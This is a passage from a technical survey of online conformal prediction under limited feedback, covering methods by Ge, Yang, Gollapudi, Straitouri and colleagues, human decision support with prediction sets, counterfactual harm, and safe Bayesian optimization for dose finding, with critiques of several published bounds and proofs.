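The main term follows from the margin. The observed share can differ from the true miss rate by ε_t, and the algorithm adds another ε_t for safety, so coverage exceeds its target by at most about 2ε_t, plus a term of order 1/t from rounding. Adding up 2√(ln T / t) over all rounds gives 4√(T ln T). (The printed proof allows 4ε_t per round, which would double the main term, but its own lemmas support the smaller figure.)

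This bound is nearly uninformative at the scale of the paper's experiments. If the loss is the distance between actual and target coverage, then K = 1 and the bound is more than 1,230 for T = 10,000. A learner that always returned every document would exceed a 90% target by 0.1 in each round, so its total regret would be only 1,000. The bound falls below this learner's regret at about 16,000 rounds.

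The more serious limitation is that the theorem does not allow set size, which matters most to the user, as the loss. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that set size is discontinuous. For any one query, it jumps by at least one whole document as τ moves. Averaging over queries can smooth out the jumps, but the theorem also requires thresholds with the same miss rate to have the same loss. Set size depends mostly on the scores of irrelevant documents, which don't affect the miss rate. Suppose the right documents always score either above 0.6 or below 0.3, while thousands of irrelevant ones score in between. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6 then have the same miss rate, but the lower one returns thousands more documents.

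The theorem applies if average set size changes smoothly with the miss rate, but a clinic or a search company would have to check this on its own data.

### Three experiments with semi-bandit feedback

Ge and colleagues tested SPS on three tasks, each with 10,000 rounds, a 90% target and five repetitions:

- *Image classification.* The learner chooses a set from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the raw outputs of a pretrained vision model as scores.
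- *Document retrieval.* For each question in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the learner chooses from 51 passages, one of which contains the answer.
- *Auctions.* A seller sets a reserve price and sees only the bids that reach it. The goal is the highest reserve price at which the item still sells 90% of the time. The bids were simulated from eBay data.

The auction gives the same feedback, although it has no prediction set in the usual sense. If the highest bid is below the reserve price, the seller learns only that the item did not sell.

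The experiments compared SPS with the method that drops missed examples, the decaying-step update, and a version of ACI that computed its quantiles only from observed scores. SPS and the decaying-step update both reached the target without setting the threshold above τ*, but SPS converged faster and had the lowest regret on all three tasks. The other two methods fell short of the target on every task. The results appear only in plots.

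The loss in these experiments penalises each unit of missing coverage 100 times as heavily as a unit of excess coverage. A learner that returned every label in every round would have a regret of 100, the same as one whose coverage was always 89.9%. If SPS averages 95% coverage, as estimated above, its regret should be about 50. The regret plots therefore show mainly that SPS does not undercover, and give little information about how useful its sets are.

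ACI failed partly because of how the experiment adapted it. Its long-run guarantee, described earlier, holds even if the quantiles are wrong, but the experiment shows that biased quantiles can still make ACI fail in practice. A seller or search company could avoid biased quantiles by updating the threshold directly.

### Thresholds as arms

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, by Yang, Kim and Park (ICLR 2026), covers queries that are not independent. An adversary can choose each query and its right answer after seeing the learner's earlier choices, and the scoring model may change from round to round. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses its threshold from a grid of K values.

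Each threshold is an arm, which turns calibration into an adversarial bandit problem. Unlike in an ordinary bandit problem, the learner can design the loss itself. Yang and colleagues use a loss with two parts. The first depends only on whether the set contains the answer and on the target α:

| Target miss rate α | Loss after a hit, 2α − α² | Loss after a miss, 1 − α + α² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
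| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

The loss is always higher when the set misses the answer than when it contains it, but the difference shrinks as the permitted miss rate approaches one half. When the set contains the answer, the second part of the loss slightly reduces the total for higher thresholds, which give smaller sets. The weight of this part tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

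The learner chooses thresholds with a modified version of EXP3.P, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. EXP3.P keeps a running estimate of how well each arm would have done and plays arms at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with these estimates. To form the estimates, it divides each observed result by the probability of playing that arm and adds a bonus for rarely played arms. It also makes a fixed share of its choices uniformly at random.

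Under semi-bandit feedback, the learner can infer more than the result of the threshold it played. Suppose it plays 0.4.

- If the set contains the right document and that document scores 0.55, every threshold below 0.55 would also have worked and every higher one would have missed. The learner can compute the loss of every arm.
- If the set misses, every threshold above 0.4 would have missed too, because it gives a smaller set. Lower thresholds might have worked, but the learner cannot tell which.

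*OCP-Unlock* uses this extra information, which *OCP-Bandit* ignores. The main algorithm, *OCP-Unlock+*, also assigns a value to the thresholds whose outcomes are unknown after a miss. It treats them as if they had missed too, but gives larger sets a slightly better value and a larger bonus. On average this overstates the value of thresholds that would have covered the answer, so the learner tends to choose large sets.

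### Does the lemma control coverage?

Low regret does not generally imply correct coverage, as the alternating scores in an earlier section showed. Yang and colleagues state a lemma that is meant to restore the link for their loss. Let MC be the share of rounds in which the learner's set missed. For any learner, the lemma says that

MC − α ≤ regret/T + C_MC,

where C_MC is a remainder described as vanishing with T. A learner with sublinear regret would then have a long-run miss rate of at most α.

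The remainder has two parts. The first, C₁, is the average difference in the size term between the learner's thresholds and a threshold of zero, and it does vanish as the weight of that term goes to zero. The second is

α × MC × g, where g = (1−α)/α − (number of hits)/(number of misses).

(In the paper, g is the product of a quantity called C_gap and a vanishing factor.) The number of hits divided by the number of misses is (1−MC)/MC. Substituting this gives

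α × MC × g = (1−α)MC − α(1−MC) = MC − α.

The second part of the remainder therefore equals the coverage error that the lemma is supposed to bound. Subtracting it from both sides leaves 0 ≤ regret/T + C₁, which contains no information about coverage.

The lemma guarantees coverage only if we assume that g is at most some small number. g is zero exactly when the learner misses a share α of the time, and positive exactly when it misses more often, so assuming that g tends to zero is the same as assuming that coverage tends to its target. Calling C_gap a constant hides this, because its value depends on how often the learner misses.

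Yang and colleagues support the lemma by measuring the whole remainder in experiments. On ImageNet with independent data and 50,000 rounds, it was 0.062 for α = 0.1 and 0.469 for α = 0.4. At α = 0.4, a remainder that large would allow a miss rate of 87% even with no regret. The remainder fell as the number of rounds increased, but because it includes the coverage error, its fall is not independent evidence that the coverage error is under control.

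### What the proof does establish

The earlier lines of the same proof do lead to a valid guarantee. A threshold of zero returns every label and never misses, so the learner's regret is at least its own loss minus the loss of that threshold. By the table above, each miss adds (1−α)(1−2α) to this difference. Rearranging gives

MC ≤ (regret/T + C₁) / ((1−α)(1−2α)).

For α = 0.1, coverage is at least 90% when regret/T + C₁ is at most 0.072. This holds for every sequence without any assumption about g, so low regret still ensures enough coverage.

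But the same bound tends to zero, not α, as T grows. A learner whose regret per round vanishes must eventually stop missing almost entirely, whatever the target was. Because the weight on set size also vanishes, even a small increase in misses outweighs any reduction in size in a very long run, so the best fixed threshold hardly ever misses. In the search system, this could mean showing nearly every document because a few queries are very hard.

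Some of the reported results agree with this. With independent ImageNet data and a 10% target, increasing the horizon from 50,000 to 70,000 rounds lowered the miss rate from 13.1% to 11.6% and raised the average set size from 47 to 55 classes. On a regression dataset of aircraft-wing noise, the miss rate fell from 6.2% at 30,000 rounds, already below the 10% target, to 5.4% at 50,000. With a 40% target on ImageNet, however, the miss rate rose from 34.0% to 35.0%. At that target, the loss for a miss is only 0.12 higher than for a hit, so the discount for small sets may still dominate at these horizons.

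The algorithm's regret bound is also weak at the scale of the experiments. Its largest term is 4.15√(K ln K / T), multiplied by the range of the loss. With K = 200 thresholds and a 15% target, this term alone keeps the bound on the miss rate above 15% until T reaches about 800,000 rounds, but the ImageNet experiments used 50,000. Over 50,000 rounds, the recommended settings also make the learner choose its threshold uniformly at random about 15% of the time. Yang and colleagues believe that a sharper analysis is possible.

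### Results against changing data

The table shows the miss rate and average set size for the three versions of the algorithm after 50,000 rounds, averaged over 50 runs. The target miss rate was 15% on ImageNet and 10% on the wing-noise data.

| Data | OCP-Bandit | OCP-Unlock | OCP-Unlock+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, independent | 21.4%, size 20.3 | 21.1%, size 21.1 | 17.3%, size 29.9 |
| ImageNet, changing scores | 22.8%, size 32.8 | 22.6%, size 33.8 | 20.0%, size 39.1 |
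| Wing noise, independent | 6.4%, size 14.1 | 6.4%, size 13.8 | 5.4%, size 13.5 |
| Wing noise, shifted inputs | 8.4%, size 16.0 | 8.3%, size 16.0 | 7.2%, size 15.8 |

None of the versions reached the target on ImageNet. Inferring the results of other thresholds made almost no difference by itself, as the first two columns show. OCP-Unlock+ missed less often on ImageNet, but its sets were about 40% larger than those of OCP-Unlock on independent data, so much of the improvement probably comes from its tendency to choose large sets. On the wing-noise data, OCP-Unlock+ missed less often and its sets were slightly smaller.

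Yang and colleagues also ran SPS and the full-feedback method MVP. On independent data, SPS kept its miss rate below the target, as its theorem guarantees, but it adapted poorly when the data changed. MVP's miss rate stayed close to the target, and its sets were the smallest on ImageNet in both settings, which gives an idea of how much the missing labels hurt the other methods.

The changes in the data were fairly mild for a method designed to withstand an adversary. The ImageNet experiment raised the model's probabilities to a different power every 10,000 rounds, which stretched or compressed the scores without changing the ranking of the classes. In the wing-noise data, the distribution of inputs changed once, after a third of the rounds. Neither test involved an adversary that reacted to the learner's choices.

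### One guess at a time

A voice assistant may be able to offer only one document and ask whether it is the right one. If the user says yes, the learner knows the answer; otherwise, it has ruled out one document. Yang and colleagues describe a 2024 classification method by Wang and Qiao that uses this kind of feedback and assumes independent data. Wang and Qiao call it bandit feedback, but Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* that it is closer to semi-bandit feedback, because a guess is a set with one element and a correct guess reveals the label.

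Learning is difficult because the guesses determine which labels the learner sees. Suppose the right document is the model's first choice for 70% of queries, where it scores 0.9, and the model's second choice for the other 30%, where it scores 0.3. A learner that always offers just the first choice sees only scores of 0.9. If it sets its threshold just below 0.9, every score it has seen is above the threshold, but its sets contain the right document for only 70% of queries.

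Propensity weighting can correct this, as it did for the clinic. Suppose the learner offers its second choice in 10% of rounds and its first choice in the rest. It then observes a score of 0.3 in 3% of rounds, and weighting each of these by 10 gives 30%. It observes a score of 0.9 in 63% of rounds, and weighting each of these by 1/0.9 gives 70%. These are the true shares, so a 90% target needs a threshold below 0.3. With 1,000 possible labels instead of two, rarely offered labels would have very large weights, which would make the estimates noisy.

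Gollapudi and colleagues list both Wang and Qiao's method and SPS as having a guarantee for independent data and regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

### When the learner sees only success or failure

Often the user does not say which document helped, so the system learns only whether the search succeeded, even when the right document was in the set. In a May 2026 preprint, Gollapudi and colleagues study this weaker feedback for any problem in which a learner selects a group of options and needs at least one to succeed. Their example is a ride-sharing platform that asks a group of drivers whether they are free and learns only whether the passenger got a ride.

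Each arm is a rule for choosing the set, such as "show the top 10 documents". After each round, the learner sees whether the set succeeded and what penalty it incurred, such as the number of documents shown. The arms must include one that shows everything and always succeeds, and one that shows nothing, incurs no penalty and always fails.

The algorithm puts a price λ on failure and adjusts it as ACI would:

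1. Estimate each arm's cost and success rate, with optimistic margins like those of UCB1.
2. If λ is at or below zero, show nothing. If λ is at or above a limit Λ, show everything. Otherwise, play the arm with the lowest value of cost − λ × success rate.
3. Lower λ by ηα after a success and raise it by η(1−α) after a failure, where η is a step size.

Suppose that showing everything costs 1, that showing the top 10 documents costs 0.1 and succeeds for 85% of queries, and that the target success rate is 90%. At λ = 1, the top-10 arm has the lower value, −0.75 against 0 for showing everything, so the learner chooses it. Its success rate is below the target, so λ rises. Once λ passes 6, showing everything has the lower value. That arm always succeeds, so λ falls when the learner chooses it. The learner therefore switches between the two arms, showing everything in about a third of rounds. Its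 success rate is then 90% and its average cost is 0.4, the lowest that meets the target with these arms.

### Why the price has no cap

Playing the two special arms at the limits keeps the price between −η and Λ + η, so coverage follows from the telescoping argument for ACI. Over any L consecutive rounds, and for any sequence of queries, the success rate differs from 1−α by at most (Λ + 2η)/(ηL). With Λ = 10 and η = 1/√T, this bound over the whole run is about 10 percentage points for T = 10,000 and about 1 point for T = 1,000,000.

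Standard algorithms for bandits with constraints cap the constraint's multiplier at Λ. Gollapudi and colleagues show that this breaks the argument, because once the multiplier reaches the cap, further failures no longer raise it. Their simulation has a 50% success target and three arms: show everything, show nothing, and a low-loss arm that always works except in rounds 800 to 1,300. With the cap, the learner kept playing the low-loss arm during the outage because its past record was so good, and the success rate did not recover afterwards. Without the cap, once the multiplier reached Λ, the learner had to show everything until it had made up for the failures.

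A second test used CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, with an 80% coverage target. The learner could return the top 0, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 labels of a fixed classifier. At first, the true label was always among the top five. Then the experiment switched to images whose true label ranked 80th or lower, so only the full list contained it. The uncapped method soon returned to the target, while the capped one kept returning small sets for much longer. The shift was designed to make one strategy fail, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how often such a failure would occur in practice.

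### The cost of learning from so little

The cost guarantee requires independent data. For arbitrary data, Srinivas's lower bound, described earlier, already rules out good coverage and short intervals together, even with full feedback. Gollapudi and colleagues therefore guarantee coverage for every sequence and low cost only when the rounds are independent draws from one distribution. With n arms and a maximum cost of C_max, regret in cost is at most a constant times

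(C_max/α) × √(nT log(nT)).

The comparator is the lowest-cost random mixture of arms that meets the coverage target on average. The proof tracks λ² across rounds. Because λ stays bounded, the sum over rounds of λ times the excess success rate is at most √T/2 in expectation. When λ is below its limit Λ, the learner's extra cost is at most λ times its excess success rate, plus estimation error. When λ reaches Λ, the learner shows everything, even if another arm looks better. Each such round costs at most C_max and adds at least αΛ to the sum. Setting Λ = C_max/α makes these two bounds equal, so the cost of each such round is no more than its contribution to the sum.

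To learn a score threshold, the learner can treat a grid of thresholds as arms. A finer grid contains a threshold closer to the best one but has more arms to try. Balancing the two gives regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, if expected loss changes smoothly with the threshold. Intervals have two endpoints and so need many more arms, which raises the rate to T^(3/4). After a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round is 0.01 for a threshold and 0.03 for an interval, compared with 0.001 for a rate of √T.

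An even simpler version receives only success or failure as feedback, not the loss, and updates the threshold directly. Its regret against the best fixed threshold is of order T^(3/4), assuming also that the success rate is not flat in the threshold. The update is essentially the one from the section on long-run coverage, with an added bound on the loss.

In simulations with an 80% target, the learner chose intervals from a grid for points drawn from a skewed distribution on [0, 1]. The success rate converged to the target. Larger steps sped up convergence but increased the loss. The version with a capped penalty had lower losses, but only because it missed the target.

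Unlike the theorem for SPS, these bounds can apply to set size itself. But they hold only on average, and the policy with the lowest average penalty can treat some users badly. Suppose showing 20 documents carries a penalty of 0.2 and succeeds for 99% of queries. With a 90% target, a learner can lower its average penalty by showing nothing to one user in eleven and 20 documents to everyone else. That policy succeeds 90% of the time, with an average penalty of about 0.18. If no other policy meets the target with a lower average penalty, the algorithm tries to match this one. To avoid this, a search company would have to compare the learner with policies that never return an empty set.

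### The four settings compared

| Method | What the learner sees | Coverage guarantee | Regret, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | The right label if the set contains it, otherwise only the miss | At least 1−α in every round with high probability, for independent data | √T, for losses that depend only on the miss rate |
| Yang and colleagues | The same | Long-run miss rate bounded by regret for any sequence, but the bound tends to 0 instead of α | √(KT) plus a term from the size discount, compared with the best of K thresholds |
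| Wang and Qiao | Whether one guessed label is right | For independent data | √T, as listed by Gollapudi and colleagues |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | Whether the set succeeded, and its cost | Long-run success rate close to 1−α for any sequence | √(nT) in cost for n arms and T^(2/3) for score thresholds, both for independent data |

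## What if a person makes the final choice from the set?

When a doctor examines a rash, a decision-support system can give her a short list of possible conditions and let her choose one. The learner then looks for the lists from which people choose most accurately, rather than a threshold that meets a coverage target.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez propose such a system in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023; published at ICML 2024). A classifier gives each condition a probability, the nonconformity score is one minus that probability, and split conformal prediction produces the list. The doctor must choose from the list, even if she thinks the answer is missing. She may choose any condition only if the list is empty. The system restricts her choice because advice helps only people who know when to follow it, and earlier work has found this hard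 to teach.

### Why the best α may not be 0.05 or 0.1

A higher α gives shorter lists that omit the right condition more often. The doctor can be right only if the right condition is on the list, so her accuracy is the coverage multiplied by the probability that she picks that condition when it is listed. The table uses invented numbers for a trainee and a specialist, and assumes that no list is empty.

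| α | Coverage | Trainee right if covered | Trainee overall | Specialist right if covered | Specialist overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 70% | 69% | 93% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 76% | 72% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 82% | 74% | 97% | 87% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 95% | 76% | 99% | 79% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 99% | 69% | 100% | 70% |

The trainee does best at α = 0.20 and the specialist at 0.01. If the clinic has equal numbers of both and must use one α for everyone, the best value in the table is 0.05.

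Since nobody knows these accuracies beforehand, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez treat each α as an arm, with a reward of 1 when the doctor is right. With m calibration records, the threshold can take only m values, so there are m arms. The bandit measures accuracy directly and does not rely on the coverage guarantee. The method does require that patients and doctors be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the true diagnosis eventually be known.

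### What one choice reveals

The *counterfactual prediction sets* are the lists that the same doctor would have seen for the same patient at other values of α. These lists are nested, because raising α only removes conditions. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez combine this with an assumption called *counterfactual monotonicity*, under which a doctor who picks the right condition from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contains it. It follows that if she misses it on a list that contains it, she would also have missed it on any longer list.

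Suppose the clinic is testing seven values of α and shows the doctor the four conditions listed for the middle value, 0.20. The table shows what the clinic can conclude about the other values once it knows the diagnosis. A question mark means it cannot tell.

| α | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the list | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
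| True condition ranks third, doctor picks it | ? | ? | ? | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| True condition ranks third, doctor picks another | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | ? | wrong | wrong |
| True condition ranks sixth, so the list omits it | ? | ? | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

In the first case, the list at 0.25 still contains the condition, so by the assumption the doctor would have been right with that list too. The lists at 0.30 and 0.35 omit it, so she would certainly have been wrong with those. For the next patient, the system uses the middle remaining value, 0.10. It needs at most three patients to get a result for all seven values.

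Successive elimination, which drops clearly worse arms, normally has to play every arm to get these results. With 120 calibration records, one pass takes 120 patients. The new version, *counterfactual successive elimination*, needs at most seven patients per pass, because each choice determines the results for about half of the remaining values.

### The regret bound and a gap in its proof

After t patients, the standard method has about t/m results for each α, and the counterfactual method has at least about t/log₂ m. An α with N results survives only while its accuracy is within about 4√(2 ln T / N) of the best, where T is the total number of rounds. Multiplying this loss by the number of patients gives the two regret bounds, up to constants:

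- √(mt log T) for a standard bandit that treats each α separately;
- √(t log m log T) for the counterfactual method.

For 120 values of α, the second bound is smaller by a factor of about 4 (√(120/7)). Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call the improvement exponential because log m replaces m.

But the proof wrongly treats the inferred results as a representative sample when it applies Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose there are only two values of α. At the lower value, the list always contains the right condition, and doctors choose it for 80% of patients. At the higher value, the list omits the right condition for 10% of patients, doctors overlook it on the list for another 12%, and they choose it for the remaining 78%.

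Each pass of the algorithm starts with the higher α. In 12% of passes, the doctor overlooks a condition that is on the list, and the algorithm also records a failure for the lower α. In the other 88%, it tries the lower α on a new patient, and the doctor is right 80% of the time. The recorded accuracy of the lower α is therefore 0.88 × 80%, or about 70%. The algorithm eventually drops the lower α, although it is the better value, and loses 2 percentage points of accuracy for every later patient. Its regret then grows linearly even though monotonicity holds, so the bound cannot hold in general for the algorithm as published.

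### The study with 2,751 people

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people online, who made 194,407 predictions. The task was to name the object in a noisy photograph, with 16 possible labels. The study used 1,200 photographs, 120 of them for calibration. It covered every list that any α could produce, so the researchers could replay different bandit algorithms on real human choices.

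Without lists, participants were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Accuracy with the lists appears only in a plot. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes experts who use systems of this kind as more accurate than either unaided experts or the classifier alone.

No experiment can test counterfactual monotonicity, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. The study could test only a weaker version, *interventional monotonicity*, which holds that people are on average at least as likely to be right with a shorter list that still contains the answer. Each photograph had too few predictions to analyze separately, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez grouped photographs by difficulty and participants by skill. Participants were more accurate with shorter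 lists, except on easy photographs, which nearly everyone got right anyway.

In replays of 1,080 rounds, the counterfactual versions of successive elimination and UCB1 had clearly lower regret than the standard ones. The UCB1 version did best, although no bound has been proved for it. To test how much the results depend on monotonicity, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shuffled the right and wrong answers among the lists that contained the true label. Even when they did this for every photograph, the UCB1 version found an α that gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

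Counterfactual successive elimination probably had lower regret because of which values of α it tried most often, not because it eliminated bad ones. After 1,080 rounds, each α has about 154 results, and the published margin is still about 0.30, so the algorithm can drop an α only if its estimated accuracy is at least about 60 percentage points below another's. The true differences are smaller than that if monotonicity holds. A list that is not empty omits the answer only when the classifier's first choice is wrong, which happens for 15.2% of photographs, and people make other mistakes at most 24% of the time. Every α therefore gives an accuracy of at least about 61%, so no two can differ by more than about 39 points.

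### Forcing a choice or allowing people to leave the list

Some participants got a lenient version that let them choose "Other" and name a label outside the list. Participants were more accurate with the strict version at all competitive values of α. At very high values, accuracy in the two versions converged because most lists were empty and everyone chose freely.

Forcing a choice from the list stops people from abandoning a list that contains the answer, but also from correcting one that does not. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing two counts from the lenient version. People found the answer outside the list less often than they missed it when it was on the list. But those misses include cases where people chose a wrong label from the list, which the strict version also allows, so the count does not show how many mistakes came from leaving the list.

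The participants were also less accurate than the classifier. A specialist who knows more than the classifier might lose more from being unable to reject a bad list.

### When the list makes a right answer wrong

A system can raise doctors' average accuracy and still lead some of them to misdiagnose cases they would have got right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this *counterfactual harm*. Its rate is the share of cases in which the person is right alone but would have been wrong with the system.

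The lists in this paper always contain the classifier's first choice, and a threshold λ controls how many other labels they include. At λ = 0 the person has to accept the classifier's answer, and at λ = 1 she can choose any label. With the best λ, her choices are therefore at least as accurate as those of the classifier alone or the person alone, whichever is better.

Suppose the clinic has records of 100 patients whom doctors diagnosed without a list. It computes the list each doctor would have seen.

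| | List contains the condition | List omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Doctor wrong alone | 18 | 6 | 24 |

Under counterfactual monotonicity, the 72 doctors in the first cell would still be right with a shorter list. Only the four whose lists omit the condition are harmed, so the harm is 4%. The clinic can compute this percentage before anyone uses the system. An earlier definition by Richens and colleagues compares what people did with the system to what they would have done without it, so the clinic would have to deploy the system first and might cause harm.

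If only interventional monotonicity holds, the data show only that the harm rate is between 4% and 22%. Among the 90 patients whose lists contain the condition, doctors would make at most 18 mistakes, as many as they made alone, but different doctors could make them. In the worst case, all 18 would be made by doctors who would have been right alone, which raises the harm rate from 4% to 22%. The experiments also gave only a range, and with the classifier from the study of 2,751 people, the upper bound was about 23% at every λ.

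### Limiting the harm and what it costs

To keep harm below a chosen limit, Straitouri and colleagues use *conformal risk control*, which extends conformal prediction from misses to other losses that cannot increase as the sets grow. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect n cases with the true label and the answer a person gave alone.
2. For each λ, count the cases k in which the person was right but the list would have omitted the label.
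3. Find the smallest λ for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the limit. This value and all higher ones are allowed.

With 199 cases, a limit of 5% allows nine harmful cases and a limit of 1% allows one. The lists in the table omit the patient's condition 10% of the time, but they would normally pass the 5% test because the doctor would have been wrong in most of those cases anyway. A clinic that used ordinary conformal prediction to guarantee at most 5% harm would need 95% coverage and therefore longer lists.

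The change in accuracy equals the share of people helped minus the share harmed. If the lists in the table also correct 12 of the 18 doctors who were wrong alone, accuracy rises from 76% to 84%, but four patients get a worse diagnosis than they would have without the system.

The experiments used the choices of the 2,751 participants and 32,431 unaided predictions by 145 other people. A statistical model estimated how accurate those 145 people would have been with lists. Lists shorter than the full set of labels always caused some harm. On the noisiest photographs tested, the λ that gave the highest accuracy caused harm above a limit of 1%. With less noise, there was almost no conflict between raising accuracy and limiting harm.

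The limit applies to the average, so most of the harm could still fall on one group of patients. It also counts all wrong answers equally, whereas mistaking a melanoma for eczema is much worse than the reverse.

*Counterfactual harm* has a different meaning in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), where the person proposes a set first and the system refines it. It measures the quality of the refinement rather than the accuracy of the person's final answer.

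### Evidence from other trials

Lists can also help as optional advice. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. Conformal sets are longer when the model is less certain, so their length is also informative.

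In preregistered trials on three tasks, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that prediction sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups than for others, and that giving every group the same coverage widened the gap. Equal coverage requires larger sets for the group on which the model does worse, and larger sets help people less. They recommend making set sizes equal across groups. A clinic that calibrates each group separately for the sake of fairness could therefore increase the inequality in its diagnoses.

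In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the link between coverage and a decision-maker's goals is unclear. A prediction set shows a doctor which conditions are possible but not which is most likely, while well-calibrated probabilities show both. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the conformal sets reliably contained the true class of a cell image but often also included classes that experts considered unlikely. The study did not test whether the sets changed anyone's diagnosis.

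In the newest trial, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a series of decisions. They had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game in which players repeatedly chose which burning tile of a forest to extinguish next. An AI agent scored the tiles from 0 to 1, and players could choose only tiles that scored within ε of the best one. These sets have no coverage guarantee, but ε controls the player's freedom much as α did for the doctor. At the best ε, the average reward was 29.65% higher than when people played alone and 2.31% higher than when the agent played alone. The researchers tested about 40 values of ε and used the same games to pick the best one, so the small advantage over the agent may be somewhat overstated.

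A bandit algorithm that does not require monotonicity searches for ε. The system adds a little random noise to the scores, so a small change in ε changes the average reward only slightly, and each game also gives information about nearby values. The algorithm divides the range of ε into intervals, tests their midpoints and subdivides the promising intervals. After n games, its simple regret is of order n^(−1/(d+β)), where d grows with the spread of near-optimal values and β sets how quickly the number of games per midpoint increases.

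The algorithm needs a limit on how fast the reward can change with ε. With the study's settings, the proven limit is above 1.5 million, but the simulations used 150. In one run, the algorithm found the best ε using 30,000 simulated games, nearly twice as many as people had played.

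## Can calibrated uncertainty keep a learner away from harmful actions?

A clinic that wants to find the best dose of a new drug has to try doses whose side effects it does not yet know. Each dose x has an unknown benefit f(x) and an unknown safety margin q(x), and is unsafe if q(x) is below zero. After each trial, the clinic measures the benefit and the margin of the dose it gave. It wants to find a dose with a high benefit while running few unsafe trials.

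### No unsafe trials, under strong assumptions

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, guarantees that with probability at least 1−δ the clinic will never try an unsafe dose. It models f and q with Gaussian processes, which predict a mean and a standard deviation at every dose. The standard deviation is small near doses the clinic has tried and grows with distance. How fast it grows depends on the *kernel*, a formula for how similar the values at two doses should be.

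The clinic must start with at least one dose that it knows to be safe. In every round, SafeOpt forms a safe set from the known safe doses and every other dose whose predicted margin is at least β standard deviations above zero. A dose with a predicted margin of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is added at β = 2 but not at β = 4. SafeOpt then selects the dose with the most uncertain prediction among those in the safe set that could still be the best or whose trial could enlarge the set.

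The promise holds only if β is large enough. As Zhang, Park and Simeone explain in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), SafeOpt assumes that q is a function the kernel can build (a member of its "reproducing kernel Hilbert space"). It also needs a known limit B on the function's norm in that space, which roughly measures how strongly q varies. If the clinic measures margins without noise, β = B is enough. With noise of standard deviation σ_q, SafeOpt uses

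β_{t+1} = B + 4σ_q √(γ_t + 1 − ln δ),

where γ_t is the most information that t measurements could give about q.

The clinic doesn't know q, so it has no reliable way to choose B or the kernel. If the kernel is exp(−h d²) for two doses at distance d, and the clinic sets h nine times too low, the modelled margin changes with the dose three times more slowly than the true margin. After the first measurement, the safe set extends three times as far as it should.

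### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

SAFE-BOCP, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, assumes nothing about q except that the clinic knows at least one safe dose. In return, the clinic has to accept a violation rate α above zero. The method keeps SafeOpt's models and its way of choosing doses, but it adjusts β after every trial. For margins measured without noise, it works as follows:

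1. Keep a running score v_t, the excess violation rate, which starts below 1.
2. Convert v_t into β. Between 0 and 1, β is the number of standard deviations within which a normal variable falls with probability v_t.
3. Form the safe set with this β, choose a dose as SafeOpt would, and measure its margin.
4. Set v_{t+1} = v_t + η(err_t − α′), where err_t is 1 if the dose was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size.

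| Excess violation rate v | β | Doses the clinic may try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 | Any with a predicted margin of at least zero |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Those at least 0.67 standard deviations above zero |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | Those at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero |
| 1 or more | infinite | Only the known safe doses |

The rate α′ in step 4 is slightly stricter than the target. Over T trials, it is

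α′ = (αT − 1 − (1 − v_1)/η) / (T − 1).

For 100 patients, a 10% target, η = 2 and v_1 = 0, this gives 0.086. A violation then raises v by 1.83, and a safe trial lowers it by 0.17. If v is 0 when a violation occurs, the clinic must use known safe doses for the next five patients. If all later trials are safe, β returns to zero eleven patients after the violation, and the method again makes no allowance for uncertainty.

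The guarantee follows from the telescoping argument for ACI. Known safe doses cause no violations, so v cannot rise once it has reached 1, and it never exceeds 1 + η(1 − α′). This limits the number of violations to αT, regardless of the shape of q or the quality of the model. The theorem is stated for every target above zero, but the proof requires α′ ≥ 0, which means that αT must be at least 1 + 1/η when v_1 = 0. A clinic that allows 1% violations among 50 patients would exceed its limit with a single violation, which the algorithm does not rule out in the first trial.

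### When the safety measurement is noisy

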